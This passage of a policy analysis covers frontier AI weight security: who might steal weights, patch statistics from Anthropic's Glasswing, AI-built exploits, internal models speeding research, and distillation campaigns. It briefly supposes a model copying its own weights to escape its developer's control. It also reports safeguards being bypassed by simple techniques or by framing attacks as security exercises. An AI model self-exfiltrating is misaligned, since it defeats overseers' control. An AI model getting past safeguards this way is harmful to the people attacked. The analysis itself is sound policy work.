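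A company that sets its own security budget has little reason to count that loss to others. Even a company that guards its weights for commercial reasons may therefore spend too little, which is one of the better arguments for a legal duty. The same problem means that a rule covering only some frontier developers protects those developers less than it seems to.

### Who steals weights, and why

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty overview, separates the possible thieves by motive. The table adds criminal groups and a rough judgement of how much each kind of thief would lose from a short lead.

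| Thief | Main aim | Effect of a short lead |
|---|---|---|
| State | Early use, or use without safeguards | Reduces the value, but a few months may still be worth a great deal |
| Seller | Payment from another state | Removes most of the value |
| Criminal group | Fraud, extortion and break-ins | Removes most of the value, since a free model is often good enough |
| Leaker | Free access for everyone | Removes most of the value, since free access was coming soon anyway |
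| The model itself | Freedom from its developer's control | Makes little difference |

A state might train away a stolen model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. After *L* months, it could do much the same with an open-weight model. Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model before its release, but much less if the model doesn't speed up AI research.

Criminals have the least reason to attempt a difficult theft. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026 hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could bypass the free GLM-5.2's refusals. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds the criminal economy back, and that a privately run AI agent could help with many of its tasks at once. On this view, a criminal gains more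 from a decent model that no company can monitor than from the very best one. A weight-security mandate does not restrict access to models whose weights are already public.

Banerjee also thinks weak attackers are very unlikely to steal frontier weights, and worries more about states. If that is right, most of the benefit of a mandate comes from stopping a few highly capable attackers. Current laws are poorly suited to doing so, because even the EU's code firmly requires protection only against non-state attackers.

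An ideological leaker would publish the model because they believe everyone should have it. A state probably would not publish it, because the developer could easily prove the theft and being caught would damage the state's diplomatic relations. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train the model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any model it suspects is a copy.

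The last possibility is that a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not monitor. The danger comes from what that particular model would do without oversight, so it remains even if a free model is equally capable, because the free model may behave quite differently. At most, equally capable open models mean that defenders have already had to prepare for unsupervised AI systems. A rule that counted only *L* would undervalue protection against such an escape.

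### The case that guarding weights is pointless

RAND's report on weight security argued that protection would become more important as models became more capable. Muffett takes the opposite view in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, arguing that attempts to control the spread of things people wanted to copy failed for the Unix operating system's source code, for cryptography, and for music and films.

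Muffett uses Unix as a precedent. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under strict legal terms that people largely ignored. Enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code from about 1975 until about 1995, when Linux, a free system that did much the same job, became a credible replacement. Most of the proprietary versions then died out. Muffett concludes that the way to compete is to share widely and innovate quickly, and that a company relying on regulation to protect its lead will lose. Muffett also argues that the security advice in RAND's report would suit a company's strategy documents but is useless for something as large and widely wanted as a frontier model.

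This is a good account of how a technical lead ends. Once an equally capable model is free, guarding the old file is pointless. But the precedent is a weaker guide to the months before that. Universities had to keep Unix source code on their own machines, so many copies could leak, whereas the customers of a closed model never hold its weights. Illicit copies of Unix also did the public little harm. Muffett is mostly asking who will win commercially. Even if a company eventually loses that contest, keeping a dangerous model from attackers for five months could still have been worthwhile.

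Banerjee guesses that another country might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, but gives three reasons to doubt it. Open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind. A buyer could not make money by offering the model to the public, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. And the weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer built it, unless the training data included the company's research secrets.

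A stolen model loses value quickly as its lead over free models shrinks. A buyer willing to pay $100 million for a seven-month lead would, at the same monthly rate, pay about $29 million for two months. The seller needs time to find a buyer without being caught, and the price falls during the search. Theft for money therefore looks unattractive, but this has little bearing on a state that steals a model for its own use.

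The main reply comes from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in early 2025, he argues that some weights will always be worth protecting because they cost billions of dollars, were trained on very sensitive data or perform very sensitive tasks. Whether many other models are worth protecting is a separate question. If governments and companies wait until an especially dangerous model exists, they may not have the technology to protect it.

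Brundage also thinks that weights are more realistic to protect than research ideas, which someone can memorise and pass on in a sentence or two. A weights file is enormous, and hardly anyone needs direct access to it, even among the developer's researchers. They can use and retrain the model inside a data centre that tightly restricts what leaves the building. The private keys behind secure websites are an encouraging precedent. Billions of people rely on these keys, and some would be worth billions to a thief, but their owners routinely keep them safe.

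The point about sensitive data is especially strong because a free model of equal ability would not contain the same secrets, whatever the value of *L*. The point about cost is weaker. Brundage notes that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about $1 billion and that training runs would soon cost more, which suggests that even a very expensive theft could be cheaper than training. But the thief could also wait *L* months and download a similar model for free. And because the developer bears the high cost of training, it already has good reason to protect the investment.

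Brundage accepts that not every AI system should be tightly secured. The reply therefore supports building strong protection and using it on selected models more than it supports a rule requiring the same protection for every model above a fixed amount of training. Brundage also expected American companies to pull further ahead if export controls stayed in place, but the gaps measured since then do not clearly show that.

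### What defenders do with a few months

A lead of a few months helps the public more if someone uses the time to prepare. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts closed models' lead at about six months and treats it as time to see a danger coming and plan for it. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched with Mythos Preview, is the best available test of that idea. It gave companies and open-source projects access to the model, or to its findings, so they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. If someone had stolen the weights at the launch, attackers would have started searching for flaws at the same time as defenders.

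The companies quickly found and fixed flaws in their own software. Within about six weeks, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of fixes.

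Open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, has been patched far more slowly. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said such flaws took two weeks to fix on average, though that figure presumably covers only the flaws that were fixed. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few fixes had appeared and criticised the company for withholding details.

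By 2 November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%. Human checking was the main bottleneck before reporting, and Anthropic had confirmed further flaws that it did not yet have the capacity to report.

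VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains the difference. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. The figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft fixed in their own products.

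The larger count also better reflects the recent pace of fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put it at 421 in early September, so it rose by 208, not 15, in about eight weeks. Even at that pace, roughly 115 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws that remained in November.

But many of those reports don't deserve a fix. Of the flaws that Garrity could compare, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Anthropic also sends some reports without checking them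 first, often because maintainers have asked for everything, which leaves volunteers to sort them.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time, so the number doesn't show whether the head start was valuable.

When GLM-5.3 arrived in late August, companies had probably closed many of the most serious holes in their own software, while open-source maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of the thousands Anthropic had found. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. jyn, a software developer, wrote in September that nearly anyone with some savings could now run a smaller version of the model continuously to attack other people's systems.

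### When the fix shows attackers the flaw

Repairing software can also create a danger. Open-source developers usually publish the code of a fix before most users receive the update, and an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. Security researchers call this window the patch gap. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (June 2026) noted that most cyberattacks already target known flaws that organisations have not yet patched. Finding a flaw from its fix used to take scarce expertise.

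Anthropic showed how far Mythos Preview had removed that obstacle. Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, the model built eight working attacks that could run code in the browser. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built eight that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The slowest of these took less than six hours.

Epoch AI's later attacks on Firefox used GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Epoch AI gave the model only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest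 attempt took 12 hours.

Each attack used about $1,000 of computing, but the whole project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, so a newcomer could not expect the same result for $1,000. In the latest versions, GLM-5.3 also had to combine the published flaw with a second one that was not yet public. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. No provider's safeguards interfered with the work, although Epoch's requests differed from a real attacker's only in presenting the task as a security exercise.

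Stealing Mythos Preview would now add little to attacks of this kind on Firefox, but it might still help against other targets. Epoch spent about as much on attacking Chrome and failed, though it warns that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Epoch also did not test whether open models can work from fixes to programs whose source code is private, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

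The experiment also shows that defenders would need to use any extra time to change how they release fixes. Firefox and Chrome ship updates every week, but a model that needs 12 to 48 hours can attack before the next one. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to get them to users faster. An extra month of lead is much more useful to a company that can do this than to a volunteer project with hundreds of unread reports.

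### How much harm a month of lead could do

The monthly harm *h* is the least certain number in the calculation. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert observed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. If a free model with strong hacking ability did so little damage, a stolen one might not do much more. But a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model on their own machines leaves no records with a provider, so investigators may not know which model was involved. Attackers were certainly using AI. In August, Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

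Scott Alexander offers a different reason to expect *h* to stay limited for criminal misuse. He argues that people dislike preparing for a disaster but react strongly after the first small one. AI will make a biological attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and a government that sees the smaller attack will act. Alexander admits that AI might improve so fast that no small attack happens before a much larger one becomes possible.

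Theft makes that exception more likely. Someone who steals a model months ahead of any public model could attempt the large attack before open models had caused the small ones. A state that used the stolen model for spying might give no warning. Under California's reporting rule, even the company it was stolen from could lawfully stay silent.

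## Unreleased and internally used models

Before a company sells a frontier model, its own staff usually use it for weeks or months. A thief who copies the weights during this period gets a model that outsiders cannot yet use. This lengthens the thief's lead by the time left before release, and a state could also use the model to speed up its own AI research.

### How long developers hold models back

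Developers rarely announce when they finish training a model, so outsiders must rely on a few public dates. The clearest dates are for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Its restricted release began on 7 April 2026 and reached about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) names the US government as one of them. On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale after developing safeguards against misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026).

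That is a wait of 63 days. Anthropic held the model back for longer than that, because its staff were using Mythos Preview before the April announcement. Fable 5 may also differ somewhat from the preview, so 63 days is the wait for a model of that class rather than for that exact model.

Even after a general release, stolen weights can be more useful than access to the public product. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's two September models are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved users, with safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Someone who stole the weights would not be limited to what Fable's customers can do, so tests of the public version may understate what the stolen model could do.

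Other cases are harder to date because the companies have not named the models. METR published a chart of Anthropic's progress in November that includes several unreleased models under labels such as "Model 2". In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of them share dates with public models but score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks the unreleased and public versions are different checkpoints, or saved copies, of the same underlying models. If so, a thief who took the internal copy would have had a slightly better model than the public one, but not a new generation.

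OpenAI has also disclosed measurements of an unreleased internal model. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that either GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased relative of it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outsiders can see the mathematical result but have to guess which model produced it and can't tell how long OpenAI had been using that model.

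Outside testing also takes time. The EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release, according to Kodama and Chen. A company that follows this advice will usually have a nearly finished model for about a month before the public does.

One to three months seems a fair estimate of the delay between completing a recent model and releasing it, though the upper end is a guess. Open models trail released closed ones by about five to eight months in general ability, so someone who stole a closed model on completion would be roughly six to eleven months ahead of open models. A particularly dangerous model could take longer to reach the public, and a company might never release one it found more useful for its own research.

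### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If internal models speed up AI research, a thief could use a stolen one to build better models. The fullest outside study of this speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

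*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so it had some reason to welcome a finding that it was moving fast. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

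Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only public models could reasonably conclude that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of the unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to defend. Governments that rely on public releases may therefore learn late that the models inside a lab have become more valuable to steal.

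The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it started using reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on a large scale to teach models to reason. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so it may simply have adopted the same technique later. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its 80% figure, so outsiders can't check them against this account. If nostalgebraist is right, a thief's research would benefit less from a stolen model and more from a stolen description of the training method.

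OpenAI's pretraining figures also point to faster progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code, using log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

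This is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change. gw points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model behind the jump as two years of research arriving at once. If so, ordinary human work and a backlog of unused computing power could explain most of the change. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply that publishes Anthropic's own curve, Kaplan (2026) notes that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning.

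The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, started from METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. METR's study influenced the new forecast more than any other single factor, so the forecast adds little independent evidence that the speed-up is real.

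AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic by a useful amount, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The speedup may have begun by the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

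### What a thief's research would gain

Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that stole it could run it privately, speed up its own research and perhaps overtake its rivals. The theft would still benefit that country after an equally capable open-weight model gave everyone else the same help, because the country would keep whatever it had discovered in the meantime.

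How large the benefit is depends on what else research needs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic study, sets out a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then relative to normal:

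*research speed* = √(*labour* × *experiment compute*)

Ten times the labour with the same experiment compute makes research only about 3.2 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. Suppose also that half of normal progress comes from better methods and half from growing training compute, which a stolen model doesn't change. Then:

*overall pace* = ½ + ½ × *research speed*

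Research that is 3.2 times as fast therefore roughly doubles overall progress. This is why Cotra thinks AI must be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten to produce the doubling METR found. Anthropic's staff estimate the multiplier at about twelve, though people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

The next table applies these formulas to three hypothetical thieves who steal a model that multiplies labour by ten. Each has the model for five months, about as long as Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.3, before an equally capable model is released with open weights. The last column shows the extra progress each thief makes, measured in months of research at its normal pace.

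| Thief | Labour | Experiment compute | Overall pace | Months of use | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As well equipped as the developer | 10× | 1× | 2.1× | 5 | 5.4 months |
| Short of chips | 4× | 0.75× | 1.4× | 5 | 1.8 months |
| Short of chips and know-how | 2× | 0.75× | 1.1× | 3 | 0.3 months |

The second thief can run fewer copies of the model, which cuts the labour multiplier to four, and it must take a quarter of its chips from experiments to run them. The third also lacks the developer's tools and experience, so it needs two months to get the model working well and then gets half as much help from it. These inputs are invented, but they show how a theft worth more than five months of research to one country might be worth about ten days to another.

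Even the first thief would match the developer's pace for only five months. The developer would still have its model and would probably have a better one by then. To overtake the developer, the thief would need another advantage, such as more chips or a willingness to skip safety testing.

Open-weight models reduce the gain from theft further. If they already triple the labour of the thief's researchers, a well-equipped thief progresses at 1.4 times the normal pace before stealing anything. The theft then adds about 3.6 months of progress rather than 5.4. The thief might also rent a public closed model, although the company selling it could notice and close the account. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, so the alternatives to theft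 are improving too.

The table could also understate how much a thief would gain. Someone well behind the frontier can still make easy discoveries that leading labs made long ago, so they may get more from each month of faster research. A thief with enough chips could also train a better model and use it to speed up research again. The third thief may not lack know-how for long. Banerjee thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's research secrets too.

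### What needs guarding before release

Protecting a model sold as a service mostly means protecting a finished file. The file sits on many servers, but customers reach the model only through the company's service, and few employees need access to the file. An unreleased model is harder to isolate because researchers are still changing it. They load different checkpoints, edit the training code and discuss results, and the checkpoints, code and results are all worth stealing.

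| What a thief might take | What it offers | Why it is hard to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | A working model, sometimes from before its safety training | There are many copies, and researchers use them often |
| Training code | The methods for building a successor | Many engineers need to edit it |
| Research notes and messages | Knowledge of which ideas worked and which failed | They sit in ordinary office software |
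| A staff account | Use of the model and the company's chips without copying anything | The activity can look like normal work |

A cap on outgoing data works well against theft of model weights, but badly against theft of research or misuse of staff accounts. At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, a large weights file would take months to send, but a one-megabyte research memo would take ten seconds. Someone misusing a staff account to query a model may need to send out only the model's answers.

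The companies behave as though this knowledge is valuable. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and told METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". When OpenAI published its pretraining results, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Withholding such information protects a company's lead, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much protection the models need.

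Two incidents in October 2026 involved this kind of information rather than weights. On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company had found the device plugged into the back of a television on 30 September and then installed a camera. The FBI says the camera filmed the engineer entering the room and checking behind the screen. The criminal complaint also describes searches for meeting rooms and calendars, and a second recorder in a bag the engineer had left unattended.

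The engineer first appeared in court on 13 October. The complaint does not describe what the recordings were for. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. If the accusation is true, the target was what people said in a meeting, which even perfect weight security would not have protected.

Later that month the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents entered through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Chowdhary (2026) lists the affected areas in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* as sales, human resources and IT.

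Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said nobody had reached its weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed normal research standards.

The incident is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's weights were easy to steal, and may even be a sign that the company had separated them properly from its office systems. But an attacker could use internal messages and salary records to work out who has access to what, and whom to bribe, threaten or impersonate. The attacker would also see any research discussed in the same messaging system.

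### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting all of this. He argued that American labs were handing their most important secrets to China through poor security. He thought China would have gained little from stealing GPT-4's weights, but could catch up at once by stealing those of an automated AI researcher. Because he expected such a system within a few years and thought strong security would take years to build, he wanted the work to start immediately.

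He considered protecting research secrets even more urgent than protecting weights. Researchers were already developing the methods behind future systems in offices where thousands of people could learn them, and he estimated that stealing these methods could be worth as much to China as having ten times as many chips. He predicted that important breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

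His remedy went far beyond what any current law requires. Data centres would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like secure military bases. Strictly vetted researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, and nobody could run code without approval from several people. He thought companies could not manage this without the government.

Aschenbrenner answered the complaint that such measures would slow research. He argued that a single lab might lose to its competitors if security slowed it by 10%, but if every American lab accepted the same slowdown, the country would keep 90% of its progress to itself instead of sharing all of it. This is a good argument for a common rule if the slowdown is about 10% and the measures work, but both are doubtful. A researcher who can't freely move code, data or results may lose much more than a tenth of the day, and a determined state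 could still recruit someone inside a lab.

Some of his predictions have held up well. He expected models able to do AI research around 2027, which is when Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher. The same forecasters think that if American labs build one soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights, which is close to what he warned about. The leading labs have tightened their security since 2024, but probably not enough to stop a leading state agency.

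His prediction about leaks is harder to judge. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and open models now trail by months. Large leaks could explain this, but Chinese researchers could also have found the same methods themselves, or learned from published work and the outputs of American models. If they can stay this close without stealing anything, tighter security at the labs would preserve less of a lead than he thought.

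Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called in November for a pause until both security and alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) are in a much better state. Aschenbrenner had earlier responded to the same danger by calling for better security so that the United States could keep moving fast.

### Which rules reach models in internal use

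The security clause in California's SB 53 covers unreleased model weights, and New York's act will too. In California, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Kodama and Chen note that these summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

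California's security clause does not mention training code, research notes or conversations. A company could follow it fully and still lose the knowledge needed to build its next model. Anthropic's proposed federal framework, by contrast, would cover the whole development environment.

The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model that a company keeps to speed up its own research could fit that description. But Kodama and Chen explain that signatories to the Code of Practice may need stricter security as a model moves through development, which implies some protection before it goes on sale. A company could argue that a model it never intends to sell never reaches that stage.

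Neither California's rules nor the EU's treat faster AI research as a danger in its own right. California's list of catastrophic risks covers weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by AI, and systems that evade human control. The EU's list is similar but adds harmful manipulation. A company that based its security on these lists could protect a model only modestly if it was poor at hacking and weapons work but excellent at AI research, even though a rival state might want that model most.

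Outsiders are also unlikely to notice if a company protects an internal model badly, since they can't see the model or the systems around it. Employees can notice, and they may be a regulator's only source of information about a model the company has not announced. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious risks, and California law protects employees from retaliation for reporting to the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking the act.

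## How capabilities leak without stolen weights

A rival can copy much of what a developer's model does without obtaining its weights. It can buy answers from the developer's public service and train its own model on them, read published research, hire the developer's staff, or steal notes and code. A rule that protects only the weights leaves these routes open, so its value depends on how quickly rivals can use them to reach the same ability.

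### Distillation, step by step

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so outsiders train on the teacher's answers instead. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about rivals who do it on a large scale without permission.

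The rival first needs accounts, and because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, a lab there has to go through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. The trade is established enough that one reseller lists bans among its ordinary business costs, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

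The rival then sends prompts in bulk, aimed at the abilities it wants. CNAS distinguishes four uses for the answers: the teacher model can write new training examples, spell out its reasoning step by step, clean up data the rival already has, or grade the student model's work. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning to prevent this kind of copying. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek responded by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Any one of these prompts can look harmless, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

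Finally, the rival trains its student to imitate the best answers. It then usually applies reinforcement learning to the student's own attempts, which the teacher's answers can't replace. But the teacher can grade attempts that a simple program can't, such as a large program converted into another language.

Distillation works best for narrow skills and for students that are not much smaller than the teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models distilled from it. R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on graduate-level science questions. A student with 32 billion weights scored 94% and 62%. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science, where guessing would give about 25%.

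Broad factual knowledge transfers less well through distillation, and distilled models may do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use. The results are also hard to predict. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, so a rival with millions of good answers would still need to do research to use them well.

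### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it said three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It has since reported much larger numbers.

| Date of accusation | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Sought reasoning, grading and censored answers on political topics |
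| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Sought coding, tool use and computer vision |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Sought coding and tool use |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Ran the campaign from 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Ran the campaign between May and July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | Routed customers' live conversations through Claude |

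Anthropic said it had traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In a letter dated June 10, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* names Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren as the recipients. Reuters saw the letter, and Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* carries the Reuters report. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

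Those figures average about 640,000 exchanges a day. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave the higher count for Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day, as WDEZ reported. The two periods overlap, so the totals should not be added. The traffic evidently continued for weeks after Anthropic described the campaign to the senators, which suggests that detecting a campaign is easier than stopping it.

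Estimates of how much training data this represents are rough. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and put the February campaigns at 150 to 400 billion tokens. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. For comparison, Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens for the imitation stage of its open model, Olmo 3. Exchange counts also don't show how many of the answers a lab kept or whether they improved its model.

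The US government has gone further than Anthropic. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accuses six companies, the four above plus StepFun and Z.ai. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

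The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. They also infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central, but these are better evidence of effort than of results.

CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports the best-known accusation, that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by covertly distilling Claude Fable 5. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Fable 5 had gone on general sale only 37 days earlier, and restrictions on it began within days. Fable's answers could have improved the last stages of Kimi K3's training, but they can hardly explain the whole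 model.

Moonshot denied the claim and credited its own advances, according to *China uses US AI models for military defense systems*. China also rejected the charges, accused Washington of seeking AI "hegemonism" and said American companies do the same thing.

Some of the evidence does not depend on American companies or officials. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. It is therefore fairly clear that large-scale distillation happens, but much less clear how much it achieves.

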